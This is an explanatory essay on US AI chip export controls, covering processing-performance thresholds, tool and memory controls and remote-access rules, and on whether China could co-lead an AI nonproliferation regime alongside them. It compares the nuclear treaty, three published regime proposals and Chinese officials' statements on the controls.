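# US chip export controls and the prospect of China co-leading an AI nonproliferation regime

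## Advanced chips, the US controls and the idea of AI nonproliferation

The US chip export controls are licensing rules that limit what companies may sell to China for building and running artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The current controls date from October 2022, and the US government has tightened, loosened and rewritten them several times since.

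An AI nonproliferation regime, by contrast, does not exist yet. It would aim to keep the most dangerous AI systems, or the means to build them, from spreading to more states or to non-state groups. Several proposals rely on the United States and China to uphold the limits together, which would make China both a target of US chip controls and a co-leader of the regime. Whether these roles conflict depends partly on how the chips work, who can withhold them, and what "nonproliferation" meant before people applied the word to AI.

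### Why frontier AI takes so many chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Such a system is essentially a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the system's outputs fit the data. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor.

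One chip is still much too slow for a training run, so developers wire tens of thousands into a cluster and split the work among them. Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s in June 2025, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

Running a finished model, known as inference, also takes chips, because every answer requires computation. The Institute for Progress explains that training is usually limited by calculating speed, while inference is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. A chip shortage can therefore restrict the use of models before it affects their quality. The Chinese lab DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked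 the chips to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

### Who designs the chips, who makes them and who makes the tools

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD, also American, sells competing ones, and Google and Amazon design chips of their own. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, which takes its figures from Stanford's AI Index, puts Nvidia at 67 percent of global AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google at 18 percent and Amazon at 11. (The shares seem to go by whose chips do the computing, and not by who owns the data centre.)

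Nvidia owns no chip factory, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the H100, the H200 and the later Blackwell chips for it. TSMC buys its chipmaking tools from a small group of firms. The most important tool is the lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds EUV machines. They cost over $100 million each, and AI Frontiers describes one at an Intel plant in Oregon that weighs 165 tons.

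Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate the rest of the tool market. The American Action Forum reports that the United States produced 41 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2024, measured by value added, and Europe and Japan produced 24 percent each. South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need.

So a handful of governments can deny access, and they have. In 2018 US officials began pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which is partly state-owned. The Dutch government blocked the sale. AI Frontiers estimates that SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019 and probably many more afterwards. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so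 a chip from Taiwan can need an American licence.

Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot slow China substantially without the allied countries that produce memory chips and chipmaking tools, and that those countries bear uneven costs. Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of key chipmaking equipment, even though policymakers and firms in Tokyo worried about losing Chinese customers.

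US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips the year before. Lutnick runs the department that administers the controls, so his figure deserves some caution. It also leaves out chips made for Huawei by TSMC. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to manufacture 2 million dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into a processor) before TSMC discovered the fraud.

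### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS needs a number that ranks them. Its measure is total processing performance, or TPP. In simplified form:

TPP = peak speed (in trillions of operations per second) × bit length of the numbers

Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Multiplying operations per second by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. A typical AI chip performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the product is about the same for both.

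The H100 shows how this works. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a page by a seller of cloud computing, lists its 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. (Data sheets also print a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. TPP does not count that shortcut.)

In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, Export Compliance Daily reported. It also added a second test based on performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could combine several small, efficient chips to match a large one. A lower category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of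 at least 3.2.

The H100's score of 15,832 is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and almost ten times the 1,600 threshold. Nvidia's H20 uses the same silicon, cut down until it met the rule. Tom's Hardware reports that the H20 is up to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work, which implies a score of about 2,370. That is just under 2,400, so Nvidia evidently designed the chip to fit the rule.

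TPP does not account for memory. The H200 has the same computing die as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but it is plainly better for running large models because it moves data to and from memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

### Finished chips, tools, memory and rented computing

The US chip controls cover at least four separate things, and Washington can tighten the controls on one while loosening those on another.

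Finished chips are completed processors, such as the H200, that can go straight into a server. A ban on them takes effect at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a "presumption of denial" for exports to China of the chips it covered, meaning that officials refuse licences by default. The United States still bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but has decided to allow sales of the older H200, a decision that Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes as short-term help for Chinese firms that lack computing power for training frontier AI. Chips are also easy to hide. Factories make them by the million, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* recounts a case in which three men allegedly bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia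 processors, which then went to Malaysia.

Chipmaking tools matter over the longer term, because a country without them can still use the chips it has bought but will struggle to make its own. The tools are harder to smuggle than chips because they are heavy, are sold in small numbers and need experts to install and maintain them. For this reason, CSIS considers controls on tools potentially more effective than controls on chips.

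High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. An H100 has five stacks, and an H200 has six of a more advanced type. A country without enough of this memory cannot make useful AI chips, however many processors it produces. As of mid-2025, Huawei got most of its supply from abroad, partly through smuggling. BIS imposed export controls on this memory in December 2024, in a rule that also added controls on chipmaking equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises the rule.

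Remote access means renting computing power in a data centre abroad instead of owning the chips. Because the chips stay outside China, this gave Chinese companies an apparently lawful way for years to use hardware they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of the most advanced US AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Data centres there served Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large-scale remote access.

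Models themselves might be a fifth item. The Biden administration's last chip rule also covered the weights of certain closed models, whose developers keep those weights secret, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced that rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removes it. But the Trump administration still restricted foreign access to two models by the American company Anthropic in 2026 because of their cyber capabilities.

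The main changes since 2022 run as follows.

| Date | What changed | Account in |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them | CSIS |
| October 2023 | BIS rewrites the chip thresholds around TPP and performance density | Export Compliance Daily |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Covington |
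| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule on chips and closed model weights | FedScoop |
| May to December 2025 | Washington drops the Diffusion Rule, then clears the H20 and later the H200 for sale to China | Bureau of Industry and Security; Institute for Progress |
| January 2026 | BIS issues the rule for licensed H200 sales to China | Tang and Tran |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |

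### The nuclear treaty behind the word "nonproliferation"

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help states without them acquire them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

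The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which check that they keep their promise not to acquire them. The agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites, audit the records of nuclear material and look for signs that any is missing. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have no such duty under the treaty. But no member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material.

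In return, the treaty affirms the abstaining states' right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for it. It also commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, a promise that many of the abstaining states think has not been kept.

The treaty relies on outside institutions for enforcement. The Agency's board can report a violator to the United Nations Security Council, where the five recognised holders are also the five permanent members with a veto. If one of them protects the violator, the Council can do very little. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

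Proposals for AI nonproliferation borrow most of the nuclear regime's structure. A few states would keep frontier AI, subject to rules, and the others would agree not to build the most dangerous systems. Inspectors would check data centres and chip stocks, as nuclear inspectors check reactors and uranium. In return, states that abstained would get useful AI services or computing power for civilian purposes. The duty on exporters is the easiest part to apply to AI, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few plants that governments can find.

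Other parts of the nuclear comparison fit AI badly. A nuclear test is a distinct event that shows a country has the weapon. No comparable event marks an AI system as dangerous, so a regime would have to choose a threshold and keep revising it. A model's weights, its trained parameters, are also just a file. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and no exporter can hold it back.

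### China as enforcer and as target

In a regime modeled on nuclear nonproliferation, China would count as a state that already has the technology. AI Frontiers found no significant gap between Chinese and American models on mid-2025 benchmarks, and although that finding is more than a year old, nobody designing a regime today could treat China as a state without the technology. Chinese companies could also supply other countries with whatever American companies had agreed to withhold. The proposals therefore make China a co-guarantor, which would follow the rules itself and help to enforce them on others and reward those who comply.

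US export law treats China as a target of controls. BIS lists it in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, together with Russia, Iran and North Korea. The stated purpose of the 2023 rule is to restrict China's ability to obtain critical technologies for modernising its military. According to CSIS, the October 2022 controls had the broader aims of impairing Chinese AI by cutting off high-end chips and keeping China from making those chips, or the tools to produce them, itself. The US has continued this policy alongside diplomacy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the remote access rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026.

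The proposed AI nonproliferation regime would thus need China to help police the spread of AI while the United States tries to keep China from obtaining advanced chips, the technology's main input. This raises the questions of whether China could act as a joint guarantor under those conditions and whether it would have reason to.

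## What a co-guarantor of an AI restraint regime would have to do

To be a co-guarantor, a state must keep the rules itself, help enforce them on others and help reward those who comply. An ordinary member keeps the rules at home but leaves enforcement and rewards to others, as most parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty do. The rules allow a recognised holder to keep the technology, but that status alone does not oblige it to police anyone. A target of denial is a state from which other governments withhold the technology or the means of making it.

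By these definitions, China can be both a target of denial and a co-guarantor, because the first term describes what other governments do to a state and the second describes what the state itself does. Any conflict between the two roles has to come from what a co-guarantor does in practice.

A co-guarantor would have to limit its own most dangerous AI development, stop its companies from exporting restricted chips and models, press other states to comply, accept inspection, and supply benefits to states that abstain. Existing proposals differ greatly in how much of this China would have to do.

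### Where three proposals put China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give China more power than any other proposal. It is an article-by-article draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group whose researchers argue that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body.

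The draft limits training by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek's V3 model, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed it. Between 50 and 100 models were already above the ceiling by mid-2025. Because many of them are open-weight, the draft does not try to stop their use and bans only further training on them above 10²³ FLOP.

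Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to a declared facility, open to inspectors, within 120 days. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at its peak, so 16 of them at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore train a small model, but would take too long to train a forbidden one for that to be practical.

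Scher and colleagues would keep only part of current US export policy. Sales of finished chips between members would have a presumption of approval, so China could buy Nvidia's best chips as long as they went to monitored sites. Sales of chipmaking tools would need the Council's consensus, which would let Washington block China's purchases. Tools would face the stricter rule because chips last only a few years while a chip industry lasts much longer, and a country could join, build factories and then leave. Read literally, the clause would also let Beijing block the sale of a Dutch lithography machine to an American factory. It is hard to imagine a US administration signing that. Countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial for both chips and tools.

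The treaty's drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist, so they list steps that governments could take now. These include keeping advanced chip supply chains within a small group of countries and working with China on standards for open-weight models that might help someone make biological weapons. In the interim, China would help with nonproliferation while the export controls on it presumably stayed in place.

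*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives China a looser role. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and they use "nonproliferation" to mean keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. They favour a world in which several "responsible states", presumably including China, hold the strongest systems. There would be no joint council. Each power would guard its chips much as it guards enriched uranium, because no power gains if terrorists get the chips. The one firm international rule they suggest is a ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists.

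Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would keep the US export controls and tighten them with more inspectors, records of resales, and licences that name each chip's recipient. Their example of a violation is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and reroutes them to China. China would therefore be both a destination for smuggled chips and a partner in keeping chips secure. They defend this combination by pointing out that the United States helped secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. But Russia already owned that material, whereas Washington does not want China to have many of the chips at issue here.

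*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) treats China as an outsider, at least at first. Under its proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The agreement would build on existing export controls and would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together control the supply chain. A chip registry could start with reports from six companies, none of them Chinese.

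Belfield sees a case for including China in the agency, since states inside the same body would have less reason to undercut each other on safety. He thinks an agency of US allies is more likely, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China could still get chips by offering assurances that the agency's members could verify. In 2024 this was more than the controls offered, but it is a weaker inducement now that Washington has cleared the H200 for sale to China without any such agency.

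### What China can already supply

Belfield's plan works only if nobody else sells what its members withhold. He wrote that most assessments put an independent Chinese chip supply years, if not decades, away. Two years later, China supplies other countries with models, some rented computing power and a few chips.

Open-weight models are the largest leak. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to think about it. People who want a capability that one developer withholds may steal the model, train a copy on its outputs, develop their own or download a foreign equivalent. Each of these routes has a rate, the rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total:

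average wait = 1 / (rate of route 1 + rate of route 2 + …)

The baseline assumes a total rate of 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers, which gives an average wait of a little over a year. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign releases account for 0.5 of the 0.95. If the United States and its allies closed every other route, the average wait would rise to only two years. Lengthening it further would require the cooperation of the country where the foreign developers are.

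Amateurs would gain even more from a foreign release, because they have almost no alternative. Commey does not conclude that withholding is always right, since it can delay defenders too, sometimes longer than it delays attackers. But a government that has decided to withhold a model needs the makers of substitute models to withhold theirs too.

American companies can delay the spread of a capability by withholding it, but only for roughly as long as Chinese models lag behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter issue of 29 November, put the American lead at nine months, up from an earlier three to six months. The nine-month figure comes from the caption of an animation and deserves little weight. Both figures describe Chinese AI in general, and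 the lag in a particular skill, such as virology, could be quite different. Still, on either figure, a capability that American companies withheld could be available as a free download within a year if a Chinese lab chose to publish it.

Huawei's Ascend chips are a smaller leak so far. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei still sells limited volumes to some countries.

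Huawei can offer third countries chips of a class that American companies cannot sell to China without a licence. Tom's Hardware lists the Ascend 950DT at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000. That is half the H100's score but well above BIS's main export-control threshold of 4,800. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, would score about 16,000, roughly level with the H100.

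Huawei also has political support for selling its AI chips abroad. Bloomberg's *Huawei set to unveil new AI chips* describes a Beijing-backed campaign to export the Chinese technology stack, and reports that Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt. Huawei can also sell the chips' computing power without exporting the chips. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the company opened its Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on 30 November, eleven days after the American restrictions on remote access took effect. A regime that monitored only cross-border chip shipments would miss these sales.

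China can stop these sales and releases. If it did, a country that the United States had refused would have few other sources for the technology.

### The five tasks under chip controls

The table shows how the US controls affect each task. The last column is a judgement about incentives and is the least certain.

| Task | Can a state under chip controls do it? | Does it need US chips? | What the controls do to its willingness |
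|---|---|---|---|
| Limit its own most dangerous development | Yes | No | Reduce it, especially if the limit would keep the state behind |
| Stop exports of restricted chips and models | Yes, though published weights are beyond recall | No | Reduce it, because they encourage a rival chip industry |
| Press third states to comply | Partly: it has trade and diplomacy, but few chips to withhold | No, but they would add leverage | Reduce it, because the state would enforce on others a policy it resents |
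| Accept inspection | Yes | No | Reduce it, because inspectors may find smuggled chips |
| Supply benefits to abstaining states | On a small scale | Probably, for a large scale | Encourage sales abroad, but as a rival to the United States |

A government can restrain its own labs without any hardware, but its willingness to do so would depend on the kind of limit. MIRI's fixed ceiling would bring American companies down to a level that Chinese companies have already reached, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up the American lead. A limit that froze each side where it stood would preserve that lead. Combined with chip controls, it would look to Beijing like a Chinese promise to stay in second place.

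The controls also make a ceiling on computation harder to maintain. Belfield acknowledges that denying a state chips gives it a reason to find methods that need fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report the run. The MIRI treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

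China would lose little by stopping chip exports now, because Huawei can sell all its chips in China. The longer-term motive for making them, independence from American suppliers, is harder to remove. Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia* quotes Xu as saying of those suppliers, "We can't be at the mercy of others forever." Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to hold 86 percent of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. An industry of that size would probably want foreign customers, and Beijing would be asking it to give up some of them under an agreement with the United States, whose export controls made the industry necessary.

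Beijing would have to review model weights before publication. The chip shortage may encourage releases, because a lab without enough computing power to serve foreign users can still publish its weights and let those users run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek's rationing of its service in early 2025 suggests that limited computing power does restrict how many users a lab can serve.

China could use its trade, loans and Security Council seat to press third states to join. Scher and colleagues expect the combined influence of the two powers to bring in nearly all other countries, with sanctions for holdouts. As a last resort, their draft allows limited military strikes on a project to build superintelligence and requires other members not to interfere. Threatening to cut off Huawei chips, however, would put little pressure on a country that gets few of them. Huawei may also hope to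 sell chips to the same countries China would need to press.

Inspection does not require American chips either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research limits, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code. But an honest Chinese inventory would reveal hardware that China was not supposed to have. Bloomberg reports that modest quantities of Nvidia's most advanced chips are still being smuggled into China.

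China's chip shortage would matter most in supplying benefits to countries that abstain. Bloomberg reports that leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic ones to run the finished models. An abstaining country would mostly want to run models, and Huawei's Ascend chips would be adequate for that, but there are too few of them, and Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent. Sales of American H200s to China might free some Ascends for export and so indirectly increase Chinese influence abroad. China could offer plenty of free models below whatever danger threshold the regime set, but only modest amounts of computing power to run them.

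A benefit also rewards restraint only if the supplier withholds it from states that cheat. As far as anyone has reported, Huawei's customers do not have to promise to abstain from anything. China could greatly expand its overseas AI business without doing this part of a co-guarantor's job.

### A China that does half the job

If China capped its own training, licensed its exports and admitted inspectors, but did nothing to make other countries comply, it would be a member under the definition, but not a co-guarantor. Controlling exports would not change that, since every party to the nuclear treaty is already expected to do so.

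Much of a nonproliferation regime could still work, because the Chinese models and chips that might undermine it would stay in China. The United States and its allies could enforce it, roughly as Belfield imagines, with more leverage than they have now. The plan of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would lose little, since China's main task under it is to secure its own chips and dangerous weights. The MIRI treaty, however, would stop functioning, because China would block almost everything merely by standing aside. The treaty's Council cannot order a challenge inspection without Chinese consent, and medium-sized training runs need a Chinese inspector's signature, even in the United States.

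This China does not press other states or reward those that abstain, and these are also the tasks for which a shortage of chips matters most. The export controls leave China with the material means to be a good member of the regime but make it harder for China to act as a co-guarantor.

Suppose that China polices misuse by criminals and terrorists, bans the publication of dangerous weights and presses its neighbours to do the same, but refuses any limit on its own labs. The recognised nuclear powers have similarly kept their weapons for decades while helping to deny them to others. Whether China would count as a co-guarantor depends on what the rules require. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aim their nonproliferation rules at rogue actors and rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain great powers, so China would break none of those rules and could help guarantee them. But it would be among the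 worst violators of the MIRI treaty, because the treaty's drafters fear superintelligence no matter who builds it.

This narrower arrangement is easier to combine with the existing chip controls, because Beijing has its own reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, whether or not Washington sells it chips. But those reasons concern dangers to China. Beijing has much less reason to restrict a popular Chinese model that criminals use mainly against American companies, and the Chinese lab would lose its foreign users if the model were withdrawn from the market.

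## How Chinese officials describe the chip controls

China's willingness to help guarantee an AI nonproliferation regime depends partly on what its leaders think the US chip controls are for. Since October 2022, Chinese officials have generally said that Washington uses national security as a pretext for keeping China behind in technology. State media, scholars and Xi Jinping have called American policy "containment". The term combines three claims that a reader could accept or reject separately: that the controls aim to hold back China's economy, that they break trade rules, and that they deny China a right to peaceful technology.

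### The official statements from 2022 to 2026

China's Foreign Ministry responded on 8 October 2022, the day after BIS announced the first controls. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the United States was abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, 2022). She said that this violated fair competition and international trade rules, and that it could not hold back China's development. She did not use the word "contain" in that answer, but she did later in the press conference, when discussing a UN vote on human rights in Xinjiang. So Beijing already had a general complaint about American policy, and it added the chip controls to that complaint.

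On 10 October, a Commerce Ministry official repeated the charge of technological hegemony but welcomed BIS's recent removal of nine Chinese entities from a trade list, according to Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022). The list requires exporters to follow extra procedures, and BIS had added 31 other entities to it at the same time. The official said the nine removals showed that the two governments could solve such problems by cooperating.

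State media were blunter. That month China Daily, a state-run newspaper, reported that officials and experts saw the controls as part of a systematic American push "to contain China's rise in technology". In March 2023 Xi told a group of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. Chinese leaders rarely name the United States so directly, but Xi was describing China's whole external environment, not chips in particular.

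Later statements mostly use the same terms. When BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, China's Commerce Ministry called the move "economic coercion", according to China Daily (2024). In January 2025 the ministry condemned the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme for chips, saying it obstructed other countries' normal trade with China.

That complaint about third countries became central in November 2026, when BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips. The Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying American law to companies outside the United States. The Commerce Ministry also threatened unspecified countermeasures to protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes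 US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) explains two decrees that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in April 2026. Decree 834 lets the government impose trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions on foreign entities that disrupt supply to Chinese companies. Decree 835 lets the Ministry of Justice identify "improper" foreign measures and order people not to carry them out, with asset freezes among the penalties. In principle, Beijing could now punish a Malaysian data centre for turning away Chinese customers to satisfy BIS. Both decrees leave key terms undefined, so the authorities have a lot of discretion about whom to punish.

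### The claim that the controls hold back China's economy

Much of the evidence for this claim comes from American officials. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that in advanced chips the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He said earlier policy had been to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm, reported that BIS tied the October controls to this aim at a public briefing. The same month the US government said it would prioritise an "enduring competitive edge" over China. Mao dismissed this as a "Cold War zero-sum mentality", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022* (2022).

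The Trump administration talks similarly. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its AI lead over China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), which quotes this remark, also quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. In November Bessent said American labs should keep their lead partly "through their access to the best chips", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

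Export controls leave more chips for American buyers but otherwise do little to improve American AI. They preserve the American lead mainly by slowing Chinese AI, so an official who defends them as a way to keep that lead is conceding that they are meant to slow China.

American officials reply that the controls address military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) presented them as protecting national security and foreign policy interests, and the 2023 rule cited China's military modernisation. Bessent has since added that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These reasons are compatible with an aim of slowing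 Chinese AI, since a government that fears a rival's army has a reason to slow the technology that army might use.

The scope of the rules is better evidence of their purpose than either side's rhetoric. A narrowly military control would depend on who the customer was, but the remote access rule covers data centres that provide significant computing power to any company headquartered in China, whatever its business. American officials justify this breadth by citing Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces. If a civilian buyer may pass its computing power to the army, checking the buyer's identity achieves little. But NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reported that the rule exempts certain recommendation systems used by online retailers and social media platforms.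 This exemption suggests that Washington does not want to damage Chinese commerce in general.

Washington's willingness to allow some chip sales for a fee weakens the military argument for the controls. In August 2025 it required Nvidia and AMD to give it 15 percent of their revenue from AI chips sold to China in exchange for export licences. In *Divergence without divorce*, an opinion article for China Daily, Chen and Chen (2025) describe this policy as favouring revenue over risk reduction. They have a point, since paying the US government a share of the revenue doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. But the payment doesn't prove that the original ban had an economic motive. It could equally mean that a later administration cared less about the military risk, or thought these chips too weak to matter much.

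There is strong evidence that the United States wants to hold back Chinese AI, but only weak evidence that it wants to hold back the Chinese economy as a whole. Beijing may see little difference between the two, because both governments expect AI to drive growth. But containment means holding back a rival's overall power, and a state can want a permanent lead in one technology while trading freely in most others.

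### The claim that the controls break trade rules

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the core treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), forbids most bans and quotas on exports. Its security exception allows a government to take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain cases, including trade in goods that supply a military establishment and emergencies in international relations.

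Chinese officials state as fact that the chip controls breach trade rules, but the legal question is unsettled. China filed a WTO complaint against the controls in December 2022, and the United States answered that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. WTO panels have rejected that view in other disputes, so China has a serious case. It would still gain little by winning, because the United States could keep the ruling from taking force by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

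China also uses instruments like those it condemns. Decree 835 claims Chinese jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China. Beijing's mineral controls of October 2025 likewise required foreign producers that use Chinese materials to comply. In August 2026 the Commerce Ministry tightened controls on drone exports to the United States and cited "international obligations such as non-proliferation", according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). The ministry announced this as part of a package of retaliation against American trade measures, so nonproliferation was clearly not the only motive.

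Chinese officials could answer that they adopted these export controls in self-defence. Still, China uses such controls so freely that it evidently accepts them as a policy tool and objects to how Washington uses them against China. That is encouraging for a nonproliferation regime, because its co-guarantors would need to use export controls too.

### The claim of a right to peaceful technology

The third claim is the oldest of the three in Chinese arms control diplomacy. In December 2021, ten months before the first chip controls, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology by 78 votes to 53. The resolution affirmed nonproliferation duties but expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. The United States voted against it. China has sponsored later resolutions on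 the same theme. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control also endorses nonproliferation while attacking selective groups of exporters that decide among themselves who may buy.

Beijing then applied this position to AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also calls for joint efforts to keep terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI. In July 2025 China presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which has since been founded there. Premier Li Qiang warned at the time that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

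China borrows the idea of a right to technology largely from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which links the right to civilian nuclear energy with its ban on spreading nuclear weapons. China's claim is weak as a statement of existing law because no treaty creates a comparable right to AI chips and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

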